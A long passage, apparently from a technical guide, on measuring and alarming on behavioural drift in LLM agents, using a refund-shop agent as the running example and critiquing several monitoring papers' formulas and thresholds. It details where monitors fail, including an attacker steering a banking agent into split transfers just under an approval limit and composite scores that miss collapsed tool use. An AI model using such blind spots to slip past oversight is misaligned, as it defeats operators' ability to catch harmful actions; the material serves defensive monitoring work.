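*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a different pattern from the one found at Princeton. Across 19 tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting, runs of the same agent made the same calls in the same order but with different argument values. Both findings can be right, because even the hard tasks in this set took only about three calls on average, so the order had little room to vary. Most of the refund agent's sessions are just as short, so its arguments may well vary more than the order of its calls.

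There are two ways to compare arguments. The first is to compare single calls, field by field. *DriftGuard* takes the first action from each of two paired runs, normalises formatting and field order, and checks separately whether the tool, the arguments and the execution structure match exactly. Dabas and colleagues allow for ordinary variation. They record the values each parameter took in five runs without the user's notes, then mark which parameters departed from those values in each run with the notes.

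Exact matching works well for arguments with few correct values, such as an order number, but poorly for free text, because it treats "arrived cracked" and "cracked on arrival" as different.

The second way is to compare the distribution of values over a whole window, which doesn't require paired runs. Suppose that 40% of the agent's refunds used to be under £20, 40% were between £20 and £50, and 20% were between £50 and £100, and that the shares are now 20%, 40% and 40%. The stability index can be calculated for these bands in the same way as for actions. The lowest and highest bands each contribute 0.2 × ln 2, so the index is about 0.277, even if refunds still make up 25% of the agent's actions.

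Rath uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence here, Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*). The result depends on which window is the baseline, and it becomes infinite if the current window contains a value that the baseline lacks. The stability index is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions.

All these measures treat the bands as labels with no order, so they would give the same result if refunds had shrunk by as much as they grew. For amounts of money, comparing means is better because it shows the direction of the change. If refunds in the three bands average £10, £35 and £75, the mean refund has risen from £33 to £46, so the agent is paying out more per refund on average. The shop might be selling more expensive goods, which it can check by dividing each refund by what the customer paid.

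None of these comparisons can detect an argument that looks normal but is wrong in context. For example, a £38 refund falls into the same band whether or not it is for the right order.

### Similarity of texts

An agent's replies can change while its tool calls stay the same. It might become curt with customers or promise refunds that it never issues. To measure such changes, operators use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compute the cosine similarity of two lists. This is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

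Rath uses cosine similarity to compare an agent's outputs at different times for inputs with the same meaning. A fall in similarity can reveal a change in tone or topic, or a new habit of refusing. The measure is a poor check on facts, since replies that confirm refunds of £38 and £83 probably have almost identical embeddings. Rewording can also lower similarity when the substance has not changed.

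Text measures can track human judgement reasonably well. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes a score for how far a long conversation has strayed from what the user wanted, and reports a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings. But that score also uses structure and timing, so the correlation does not show how well text similarity alone matches human ratings.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, tests a text measure in more detail. The system looks for "persona drift" in coding agents, meaning that an agent forgets the user's instructions, repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out, or invents past agreements. Before using it, someone writes a set of short sentences called anchors. Positive anchors describe good practice, such as checking a deployment by opening the live site, and negative ones describe known mistakes, such as writing a password into a file. The system then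 takes these steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the user's latest prompt and every anchor.
2. It averages the three highest similarities to positive anchors, and does the same for negative anchors.
3. It subtracts the negative average from the positive one.
4. If the result is below −0.032, or if the prompt is very similar to any single negative anchor, it adds a warning to the text that the agent receives.

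The score depends entirely on the user's prompt, so it would stay the same if the agent changed completely while users went on asking for the same things. It might be useful for spotting requests that tend to lead agents into mistakes, but it does not measure behavioural drift.

The system's accuracy is uncertain even as a classifier of prompts. Wang wrote 100 test prompts by hand, half in line with good practice and half not, and reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92. The AUC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen good prompt above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.835 before Wang studied the bad prompts that the system had missed, turned ten of them into new negative anchors and tested on the same 100 prompts again. The rise to 0.92 is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would rank new prompts, as Wang acknowledges.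 In the abstract, Wang claims an AUC of 0.83 on a separate set drawn from real sessions, but in the body of the paper promises the figures for that set at a later date.

Rewording the anchors produced the largest gain. The AUC was 0.51 when they were general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and rose to 0.79 when they were rewritten as first-person descriptions of concrete tasks. The measure therefore depends heavily on whether the reference texts resemble the texts being compared with them, and an operator who compares replies with a written description of good service should expect the same difficulty. Wang also found that automatic messages from the software around the agent had caused many false alarms, and estimates that filtering out these messages eliminated 80% of all false alarms. The refund shop would likewise need to remove courier notifications and similar messages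 from its traces.

Wang separately tested whether the warning changes what an agent does. Six models from different companies answered 20 bad prompts with and without it, and a seventh model rated the answers from 0 to 1 on four kinds of good behaviour. The average rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only resistance to inventing past agreements improved by a statistically significant amount, from 0.800 to 0.871. One such result among four comparisons isn't very surprising, and it would not remain significant after the standard correction for multiple tests. Refusal of destructive actions fell from 0.848 to 0.822, which could also be due to chance. Wang suspects that a warning that spells out a destructive command can draw the model's attention to that command.

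### Rule violations

To count rule violations, an operator needs the written rules and a way to test each action against them. At each turn, Bhardwaj and colleagues divide the number of hard rules the agent kept by the total number of hard rules, and do the same for soft rules. An agent that breaks one of four hard rules gets a hard-rule score of 0.75 for that turn.

If the shop adds sixteen more rules that the agent follows, the fraction for the same breach becomes 0.95, although the breach is no less serious. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a turn as compliant with the hard rules only if the score is exactly 1. For soft rules, they let the score drop if it recovers within a set number of turns.

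Rabanser and colleagues count the share of tasks without violations and measure severity separately. In each task that has a violation, they give the worst one a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Measuring severity only in these tasks prevents a large number of clean tasks from making the violations look mild. Their customer-service rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customer pressure. According to Princeton HAL's *Key Findings*, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

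Applying a rule about giving in to pressure requires judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. Agreement between such judges can look better than it is. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, three models judged whether an agent's first violation had helped it with its task. They agreed 92.4% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.045. Nearly all the violations received the same label, so the judges would have agreed often even without assessing each case carefully. Another coefficient, which is less affected by such uneven labels, was 0.921. The judges may be accurate, but the test had too few unusual cases to show whether they could recognise one.

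The judges labelled 85.4% of first violations as advancing the task and showing no competing sign of error. If those labels are right, an operator who tracks only completed tasks could see steady or even rising success while the agent breaks more rules.

As the earlier proof in *From Admission to Invariants* showed, a count of violations misses any change in behaviour that breaks no rule. The paper also tries to demonstrate this with a simulated agent that chooses among six tools, from safe reads to risky delegation. Over the first 50 steps, the agent picks safe tools about 75% of the time. In the first scenario, that share then falls gradually to 15%, and the agent mostly uses moderately risky tools. In the second, the mix of tools stays close to the baseline, but the chain of agents that pass work to one another grows from one link to five. The third also changes the mix of tools, with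 a larger share of risky ones.

The paper's drift score is a weighted sum of three measures. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agent's current tool shares and those in its first 50 steps. The second is the average risk rating of the tools used, with ratings fixed in advance from 0.10 to 0.90. The third is the change in the length of the delegation chain, divided by twice its usual spread and capped at 1. The rule check recorded no violations in any run, while the score rose until it passed its threshold.

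| Test | What changed | Threshold | Steps from start of drift to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 300 steps | Tools (first scenario) | 0.20 | 206 |
| Simulation, 300 steps | Delegation | 0.20 | 80 |
| Simulation, 300 steps | Tools (third scenario) | 0.20 | 208 |
| Simulation, 1,000 steps | The same three changes | 0.20 | 744, 286 and 752 |
| LangGraph agent framework, six runs | Tools and delegation | 0.20 | 126 on average |
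| n8n workflow | A scripted series of events | 0.30 | 9 |

The abstract gives the range of delays as 9 to 258 steps after the drift began, but the 258 is counted from the start of the run. The drift began at step 50, so the longest delay in the 300-step runs was 208 steps. The delays in the 1,000-step runs are much longer, apparently because the simulation spreads the same change over more steps.

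The tests recorded no violations, but none was possible. The rules banned two tools, neither of which was among the six the agent could choose, and limited delegation to ten links, while the chain never exceeded five. None of the tests used a language model. A program chose the tools at random in the simulations, a stand-in for a model did so in LangGraph, and n8n received scripted events. The experiments confirm that the formulas respond to change within the rules, but they don't show how often real agents change in this way.

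The divergence can also be high in a short window without any drift. In one simulation, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.150 in the first 50 steps, before any drift. It was 0.243 in the last 50 steps, when the agent was using safe tools only 26% of the time.

### Refusals, escalations and human corrections

Some of the most useful measures are simple rates. The shop can divide the number of refusals, escalations or human corrections in a window by the number of sessions in that window and compare the result with the baseline. Unlike a divergence, the difference has a sign, so the shop can see whether the agent escalates more or less often than before.

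The denominator affects how large the change looks. In the changed week, escalations rose from 25% to 40% of actions. If each session consists of a look-up followed by either a refund or an escalation, the 200 actions make up 100 sessions, and escalations rose from 50% to 80% of sessions. Both figures are correct, but the second is easier to plan around because it shows what share of customers need a member of staff.

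An agent that refuses or escalates more often hasn't necessarily become worse. Rabanser and colleagues told the model that checked for violations not to penalise an agent for refusing a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, because the refusal is correct. The refund agent might be escalating more because the shop lowered its refund limit or because customers are sending harder cases.

How staff resolve the escalated cases can help explain the change. Suppose they granted a refund in 20 of the 50 escalations in the baseline window and in 50 of the 80 in the changed week. Including the agent's own refunds, customers received 70 refunds in each window. If the requests were similar, the agent is probably escalating claims that it used to settle correctly, giving staff 30 extra cases.

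Correction rates depend on which cases staff review. If staff see only the cases that the agent escalates, they cannot correct a refund that it should not have issued. An agent that stopped escalating would then have no corrections, however many bad claims it paid. The shop should therefore check a random sample of completed refunds every week and divide the number it reverses by the number it checked.

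## Combining the measures into one score

For the changed week, the shop has a divergence of 0.037 bits and an escalation rate that rose from 50% to 80% of sessions. It might also have an edit distance, a mean refund in pounds and a count of broken rules. These measures have different units, so a designer who wants one composite score has to choose how to rescale them to a common range, how much weight to give each, and whether to add or multiply them. Any of these choices can determine whether an alarm goes off.

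### Rescaling unlike quantities

Rescaling can make the same change look trivial or alarming. The table shows three ways to rescale the changed week's divergence, which the shop computed from 200 actions.

| What the designer divides by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest possible value | 0.037 / 1 | 4% of the maximum |
| The value that chance usually produces | 0.037 / 0.0018 | About 20 times ordinary noise |
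| The largest value the shop will accept, say 0.05 | 0.037 / 0.05 | About three quarters of the limit |

Dividing by the largest possible value is easy because it needs no data. But the divergence reaches 1 only if the agent abandons every action it used in the baseline, so in practice this component will hardly move the composite, even with a large weight. Dividing by ordinary variation requires a record of steady windows. The 0.0018 in the table assumes that a steady agent picks each action independently at the baseline shares. Dividing by a limit is harder because the shop must decide in advance how much change it can accept, but it gives staff a number they can interpret and act on.

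A composite score can also mislead when it mixes measures of change with measures of level. The score in *From Admission to Invariants* includes the average risk rating of the tools the agent uses, which is above zero even if the agent behaves exactly as it did at approval. In one simulation with an alarm threshold of 0.20, the score was 0.15 over the first 50 steps, before any drift. The drift that followed added only 0.06. Subtracting the baseline's average risk would have made this component start near zero.

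### The Agent Stability Index

Rath's Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning steps, match between confidence and accuracy |
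| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, argument values |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement rate, messages per handover, how far each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, human corrections |

The alarm goes off when the index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If all three tool-use measures fall to zero while every other measure stays perfect, the index is 0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, so the alarm does not go off. In the shop, the alarm would miss an agent that calls different tools, in a different order, with different arguments, while its replies to customers read as they did before.

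Real agents won't score perfectly on everything else. In Rath's simulation, the index started at about 0.94. If the other three groups stay at 0.94, they contribute 0.705 to the index, so it drops below the alarm threshold of 0.75 only when tool use falls below 0.18. A total collapse in tool use would trigger the alarm, but a fall from 0.94 to 0.18 would not, even though a mild decline to 0.74 in every group would.

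Rath gives no reason for the weights, and some are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Rath calls the rate of human corrections "the ultimate drift indicator" but gives it a third of the smallest group weight, or 0.067, the same as output length. Even if people had to correct the agent in every interaction, that measure alone could lower the index by at most 0.067.

The paper also doesn't explain how to rescale the measures, several of which have no natural range from 0 to 1. For tool choice it uses the chi-squared statistic, which was 36 in the changed week. One operator could convert this to 1/(1 + 36), or 0.03, which suggests that almost no stability is left. Another could divide 36 by 600, the largest value possible for this baseline and a window of 200 actions, and subtract the result from 1 to get 0.94. With a weight of 0.083 for this measure, the index would lose 0.081 under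 the first conversion and 0.005 under the second, so two operators could both follow the paper and get different scores from the same traces.

The refund shop would also have a problem with the coordination group, because it has only one agent and nothing to enter there. If it enters 1, a quarter of the index always has a perfect score, and the collapse in tool use triggers no alarm. If it drops the group and scales up the other weights, tool use counts for a third of the index, and the same collapse lowers the index to 0.67 and triggers the alarm.

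Rath uses several cut-offs, which makes the results difficult to relate to the alarm:

- Below 0.75 for three windows in a row, the system detects drift.
- Below 0.85, drift counts as "detectable". The simulated systems reached this point after a median of 73 interactions.
- Below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions, a case enters the paper's classification of drift patterns.

The median of 73 interactions is therefore not the time to the alarm, which requires a lower index and three windows.

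The performance losses Rath reports come from simulation, as do all 847 workflows: 412 in enterprise automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. The paper's list of limitations obscures this by referring to data from "enterprise applications in financial services".

Even within the simulation, the evidence for the losses is partly circular. Rath compares systems with an index below 0.70 with systems above 0.85, and reports 0.98 human interventions per task in the low-index group and 0.31 in the high-index group. Since the index includes the rate of human corrections, sorting systems by the index also partly sorts them by how often people intervened.

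### The score in Agent Behavioral Contracts

Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework by Bhardwaj and colleagues, uses only two components and computes drift as 0.6 × rule shortfall + 0.4 × Jensen-Shannon divergence. The rule shortfall is the weighted share of rules that the agent breaks, so an agent that breaks one of ten equally weighted rules has a shortfall of 0.1.

In the changed week, the refund agent broke no rules, so its score is 0.4 × 0.037, or about 0.015. If it had broken one of ten rules, the score would rise by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, to about 0.075. When the rules are weighted equally, this increase is the same whether the agent looked up an order a step late or refunded more than the customer paid.

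A single hard violation breaches the contract whatever the score, so the framework doesn't rely on the score to catch serious breaches. The contract also sets a minimum probability that the agent gets through a session with no hard violation, and the same minimum applies to the probability that it recovers from soft violations in time. This design is sound, but it protects the shop only if staff see the breach itself, and a dashboard that shows only the drift score would display 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1.

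Bhardwaj and colleagues also model how the score changes over time. A natural drift rate, α, raises it, and a recovery rate, γ, lowers it in proportion to its size, so its long-run average is α/γ. Their design criterion is that γ should exceed α, which keeps the average below 1. This guarantees very little, because the score can't exceed 1 anyway. An average of 0.9 would meet the criterion with the agent breaking more than four fifths of its rules. The shop would do better to set a target for α/γ, such as 0.05.

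The framework has a further composite, a reliability index with four terms:

- 0.35 × compliance with the rules
- 0.25 × (1 − drift)
- 0.20 × 1/(1 + *E*), where *E* is the number of violation events
- 0.20 × stress resilience, which is compliance under stress divided by compliance in normal conditions

If stress resilience is 1, the changed week gives an index of about 0.996. One violation of one of the ten rules lowers it to about 0.846, because the violation reduces compliance, raises drift and adds an event. Two thirds of that drop comes from the event term, which falls by 0.1 at the first event, 0.033 at the second and only 0.002 at the tenth. An operator watching this index would therefore notice an agent's first violation, but might not notice further violations by an agent that already had many.

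### What per-action averages leave out

The scores so far describe an agent's actions in aggregate. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) work through a case in which every action looks normal and only the combination is harmful. Their system, RiskGate, rescales each of three measures as (limit − current value)/limit, using the operator's limit for that measure. The result is 1 when there is no drift, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. RiskGate's index is the weighted average of the three results, with weights of 0.5 for safety (drift in transactions and tool calls), 0.3 for fairness between groups of customers and 0.2 for stability.

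In the example, an attacker gets a banking agent to attempt five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes. Any transfer of $5,000 or more would need a second approval. The index starts at 0.5 × 0.941 + 0.3 × 0.920 + 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.913. The first four transfers barely change it, because 20 of the agent's previous 100 operations were also transfers. Measured drift is 0.00184 bits, well below the drift limit of 0.085. A separate rule that checks the whole plan then blocks the fifth transfer, because the payments to that destination are each below $5,000 but together exceed it.

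By that point the attacker has $19,200. As Marín and Chaudhary define the rule, it needs only three such transfers, so it could have blocked the third. They don't explain the delay. They acknowledge that the case is a calculation with assumed values, not a test of running software. It still shows that no choice of weights would have helped, because none of the three measures recorded that the transfers went to the same place.

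Monitoring of the refund agent has the same weakness. Suppose one customer obtains five refunds of £95 in a day, each below the £100 limit. If the window still contains 50 refunds in 200 actions, the divergence in action shares is zero, although £475 has gone to one person. The shop needs a rule on the total refunded to each customer over a period.

Another of RiskGate's worked cases shows an average hiding a problem that one of its components reveals. An agent screens 500 loan applications. It starts by blocking 12% of applications from every group, but its block rate for a minority group climbs steadily to 38%. The difference of 26 points exceeds the limit of 25, so the fairness measure ends at −0.04. The index is still 0.634, which the paper's key describes as healthy. RiskGate would detect the breach only because it also classifies the agent by its worst measure.

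The index is even less useful for prediction. After 300 applications, a straight line through its recent values suggests that it will reach zero in another 1,219, but the fairness measure will reach its limit in about 181. Marín and Chaudhary call the longer estimate "conservative", but it overstates the time left, which is the more dangerous error. Unfairness alone could never bring the index to zero, because RiskGate caps each measure at −1. With the other two measures unchanged, the index would stay near 0.35 even if the agent blocked every minority applicant.

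### How designers choose weights

Few designers describe where their weights come from, but Quadri (2026) does in *KYA*. KYA ("Know Your Agents") is an open-source system that gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, based mostly on how the operator has set up the agent. For example, each tool that can change data adds 4 points, and the absence of human oversight adds 30. This isn't a drift score, because it doesn't compare behaviour with a baseline, but it involves the same problem of how to weight the components.

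Quadri drew the default weights from published governance guidance, in-house adversarial tests and expert judgement, and does not claim they are optimal. Calibrating them against data from real use remains future work. Anyone can inspect the weights, and an organisation that uses KYA can make them stricter but not looser. This is a reasonable way to handle unvalidated weights, though stricter weights will also flag more harmless agents.

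KYA also combines ratings in different ways. It takes the highest rating that applies for data sensitivity, because an agent that handles medical records isn't more dangerous for also handling internal memos. It adds the ratings for the agent's powers, because an agent that can both run code and control the operating system is worse than one that can do only one. It then multiplies the total for certain combinations, for instance by 1.5 if an agent can run code and takes input from users.

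Quadri scored six agent definitions with and without the multipliers. The multipliers moved two of them into a higher risk band, raising one score from 63 to 94 and the other from 57 to 68. But six chosen cases aren't enough to establish that the new bands are more accurate.

Another part of KYA's score does depend on behaviour. It counts several kinds of misconduct over 24 hours, such as calls to forbidden tools and data leaks. For each kind, it multiplies a weight by log₂(1 + count), then adds the results and caps the total at 50. The logarithm stops one frequent kind of event from dominating. According to Quadri, this makes one forbidden call and one leak look more suspicious than ten forbidden calls, but that is true only if a leak weighs at least about two and a half times as much as a forbidden call. If both weights are 1, the mixed case scores 2 and the ten calls score 3.46.

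KYA adds this behavioural part to the rest and caps the total at 100. An agent whose set-up already scores 100 can therefore start to misbehave without any change in its total. Operators have to look at the behavioural part separately to detect drift in high-risk agents.

Microsoft offers a score without an explanation of its weights. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announces a trust score from 0 to 1000 with five behavioural tiers. A Microsoft author who posts as mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, explains how the score controls what an agent may do:

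| Trust score | Default privileges |
|---|---|
| 900 or more | Full system access, including changes to policies |
| 700 to 899 | Coordination of other agents and wider tool access |
| 400 to 699 | Standard tools within the agent's assigned scope |
| Below 400 | Read-only access in an isolated environment |

New agents start at the lowest level, and operators can change the cut-offs. Neither post gives a formula, so readers can't work out how many good actions offset a bad one. The score also decays without positive signals. If the refund agent had a score of 410 and the shop switched it off for a fortnight, it might return with fewer than 400 points and no permission to issue refunds, despite behaving as before. This decay may be a sensible precaution, but it means a fall in the trust score is not necessarily evidence of drift.

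The toolkit has a separate safety limit, which restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. Two violations in a window of 200 actions therefore don't trigger it, which would be acceptable for late look-ups but not for refunds larger than the customer's payment. A hard rule against such refunds is better enforced by the toolkit's policy engine, which checks each tool call before the agent can execute it.

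### Averages, products, worst components and gates

A weighted average lets a good result on one measure compensate for a bad result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that no choice of positive weights avoids this. Suppose a critical measure has weight *w*. A system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else gets an average of 1 − *w*. A system that scores slightly less than 1 − *w* on every measure gets a lower average, even though it does better on the critical one. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any weighted average of measures between 0 and 1.

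A geometric mean reduces this compensation by multiplying the measures. For the Agent Stability Index, the designer would raise each group's value to the power of its weight and multiply the four results. A worst-component rule goes further by reporting only the lowest value. The table applies all three methods with Rath's weights.

| State of the four groups | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Worst group |
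|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tool use at 0.20, the rest at 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Tool use at 0, the rest at 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| All at 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

If an alarm goes off whenever the combined score is below 0.75, the average triggers it only when all four groups are at 0.74. The other two methods trigger it in that case and in both cases where tool use has broken down.

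The geometric mean, however, is very sensitive to small values. If one measure is 0.001 instead of 0.01, perhaps because of rounding, the result falls from 0.32 to 0.18 when the rest are perfect. The geometric mean also works only on a scale where 1 means stable. On a scale where 0 means no drift, one unchanged component makes the product zero. If Bhardwaj and colleagues multiplied their two components instead of adding them, an agent that broke no rules would score zero however much its actions changed.

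A worst-component rule is easy to explain, and staff know which measure to investigate. *ToolContractGate* (2026) uses a version of it for individual tool calls. The software lists every violation it finds and acts on the most severe. For drift, the drawback is more false alarms. If twelve independent measures each have a 1% chance of crossing their limit by accident in a given window, at least one will do so in about 11% of windows.

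Averages do better when a change is small and spread across many measures. Suppose each of twelve independent measures moves by one standard deviation, its typical spread. None looks unusual alone, but averaging cancels much of the noise, so the average moves by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. An operator who looked only at the worst component would probably miss this drift. Real measures are often correlated, which makes the advantage smaller.

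An operator can keep the average and add gates, which are requirements the agent must meet whatever its other results. Gates prevent good results from offsetting bad ones where that would be dangerous. Lonkar's acceptance rule requires the overall score to reach a minimum and the error rate on every critical item to stay below that item's maximum. A composite can then rank the systems that pass.

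Gates need enough evidence to be meaningful. Lonkar requires the upper confidence limit of an error rate, not just the observed rate, to be below the maximum. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 independent cases with no errors, the same number it needs to check a proposed baseline. For a maximum of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. To be 95% confident about five 1% gates at once, it needs about 460 error-free cases for each gate. A small shop can therefore use only a few statistical gates like these.

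Gates on individual actions don't need a sample, because software can check every call. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) blocks the first call that would violate a rule. Its rules can also cover more than one action. For example, if a rule requires a confirmation after each refund, the obligation stays open until the agent sends one. The same rules can be applied to recorded traces, so the shop could test them on last month's sessions before enforcing them. *ToolContractGate* also allows testing before enforcement, because it has a mode that records the decision it would have made but lets the call through.

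A gate shouldn't require one exact sequence of steps, or it will fail an agent for harmless variation. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include a justified refusal to decide or an escalation. For a doubtful claim, the shop could accept either a refund that meets its policy or an escalation to staff.

### Testing sensitivity to the weights

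An operator can use a spreadsheet to test whether a score depends too heavily on its weights. The test uses a few windows that the operator has already examined, plus a few invented failures. The operator recomputes the score with each weight somewhat higher and then somewhat lower, adjusting the others so that they still add up to 1, and checks whether the order of the windows changes or any of them crosses the alarm threshold.

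The Agent Stability Index fails this test when tool use collapses. If tool use scores zero and every other group scores perfectly, the index equals 1 minus the weight of tool use. Rath's weight of 0.25 gives an index of 0.75, which doesn't trigger an alarm, but a weight of 0.26 would trigger one.

The shop could compare three weeks using the score of Bhardwaj and colleagues. The first is the changed week. In the second, the agent stops issuing refunds and escalates every case, so its shares are 50% look-ups and 50% escalations, with a divergence of 0.156. In the third, its shares match the baseline, but it breaks one of ten rules.

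| Weights (rules / action shares) | Changed week | All cases escalated | One rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 (default) | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.078 | 0.050 |

The changed week comes last under all three sets of weights, but the order of the other two weeks depends on the weights. At the default weights, the week in which the agent escalated everything scores slightly higher than the week in which it broke a rule. A small increase in the weight on rules reverses that order.

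Which of those weeks is worse depends on which rule the agent broke, so better weights won't settle it. If the agent refunded more than a customer had paid, the shop should make that rule a gate and remove it from the score. If it only looked up an order late, the shop may be right to worry more about the week without refunds, when its staff had to handle every case.

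## Setting the threshold and testing the alarm

Someone must choose a threshold before a drift score can trigger an alarm. Setting it too low causes false alarms, and setting it too high lengthens the detection delay. The refund agent's population stability index was 0.208 in the changed week. To decide whether that deserves an alarm, the shop needs to know how high the index goes when the agent has not changed, which depends heavily on how many actions the shop has counted.

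### Rules of thumb from credit scoring

The population stability index has conventional thresholds. Users take a value below 0.1 to mean that little has changed, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 to mean a small or moderate change, and a value above 0.25 to mean a substantial change that requires action. The changed week would count as moderate, although staff handled 60% more escalations than before.

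These thresholds come from lending. Pruitt (2010), of the card issuer PREMIER Bankcard, presented the index as an industry "best practice". The thresholds spread without a statistical justification. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, noted that banks applied them "without reference to Type I or Type II error rates", that is, without working out how often they would cause a false alarm or miss a real change. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, still uses a threshold of 0.25 for credit decisions and describes it as an industry heuristic.

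Lenders have plenty of data. Solozobov compares loans from each of ten years with those from 2008, and the smallest yearly window contains 4,716 loans. An agent's window may contain only 50 or 200 actions, so chance moves the shares much more.

With no drift at all, the index has an average of about (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of tools, *n* the number of actions in the baseline and *m* the number in the window. The formula follows in three steps:

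1. When the differences are small, the index is close to Σ (*q* − *p*)²/*p*.
2. Chance alone gives each squared difference an average of *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). Dividing by *p* leaves (1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*).
3. The shares add up to 1, so the sum of 1 − *p* over all *k* tools is *k* − 1.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that, for large samples, a rescaled version of the index follows a chi-squared distribution, so a sound threshold depends on the sample size and the number of groups. The last column of the table uses that distribution.

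| Tools | Actions in baseline | Actions in window | Average index with no drift | Level that 5% of steady windows exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 200 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

With 3 tools and 50 actions on each side of the comparison, a threshold of 0.25 happens to work tolerably, with false alarms in about 4% of windows. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises that to about 29%. With 20 tools, nearly every window from a steady agent would exceed 0.25.

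The figures for 20 tools at 50 actions are rough because the approximation is poor for rare tools. Even if all 20 are equally common, with a 5% share each, each tool has about an 8% chance of being absent from a window of 50 actions, so a typical window lacks one or two tools by chance. Like the new discount codes in the earlier example, each missing tool adds about 0.19 to the index if the software replaces the zero share with 0.1%.

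In larger samples, the same rules of thumb are too lax. Suppose refunds rise from 25% to 35% of actions and escalations fall from 25% to 15%. The index is 0.085, so by the usual rule little has changed. But with 2,000 actions in the baseline and 200 in the window, chance would produce a value this high less than once in 1,000 windows. The agent has almost certainly changed, and it is issuing refunds in cases it used to hand to staff.

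### Calibrating the threshold on the agent's own data

The table above is calculated as if the agent chose each action independently, which no real agent does. Richard and colleagues point out that random variation behaves differently along a chain of steps, because each output becomes the next input. In the shop, a look-up always comes first and one refund or escalation follows, so the share of look-ups can't vary. If an agent sometimes gets stuck and calls the same tool thirty times, its shares would vary much more than the formula gives.

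The shop can avoid these assumptions by resampling its own baseline. Suppose the baseline has 1,000 accepted sessions, containing 2,000 actions in total, and the shop compares it with windows of 100 sessions.

1. Software draws 1,000 sessions at random from the accepted ones, putting each back after drawing it so that it can come up again. This is an imitation baseline.
2. It draws another 100 sessions in the same way as an imitation window.
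3. It computes the score for this pair exactly as it would in service.
4. It repeats these steps 10,000 times and sorts the scores. All of them come from an agent that hasn't changed, so they show what chance can do.
5. The shop chooses a false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that only 100 of the 10,000 scores exceed.

For the refund agent, this gives a threshold of about 0.04, compared with about 0.05 if its actions were independent. The changed week (0.208) and the week with 35% refunds (0.085) are both well above the 0.04 threshold. The procedure also works for an edit distance or a composite score, because it needs no formula for the noise.

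Drawing whole sessions keeps each look-up together with the refund or escalation that followed it. The two draws also have to be the same sizes as the windows compared in live monitoring, because a threshold set using windows of 400 sessions would be far too strict for windows of 100.

Choosing a false-alarm rate means deciding how much staff time to spend investigating false alarms. If the agent handles 100 sessions a day and the shop computes the score daily, a 1% rate means three or four false alarms a year, and a 5% rate means about eighteen. An operator with enough traffic to fill a scoring window every hour would get nearly ninety a year at 1%.

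### A calibration error that flagged sound agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj show how badly a mismatched calibration can fail. Their monitor measures the reasoning an agent writes down before it acts, which they acknowledge does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. For agents in the highest risk tier, the baseline is the average embedding of this reasoning over 500 approved runs, and the window is the average over the latest 100 runs. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages.

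A common shortcut is to split the 500 approved runs into halves and use the distance between them as the measure of ordinary noise. But each half's average comes from 250 runs, whereas the average in service comes from only 100 and so varies more. The noise in this score is proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*m*, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of runs in the two averages being compared. This is 0.008 for the two halves and 0.012 in service, where 100 runs are compared with all 500 approved runs. Scores in service are therefore about 50% higher than those used to set the threshold, even when the agent is steady.

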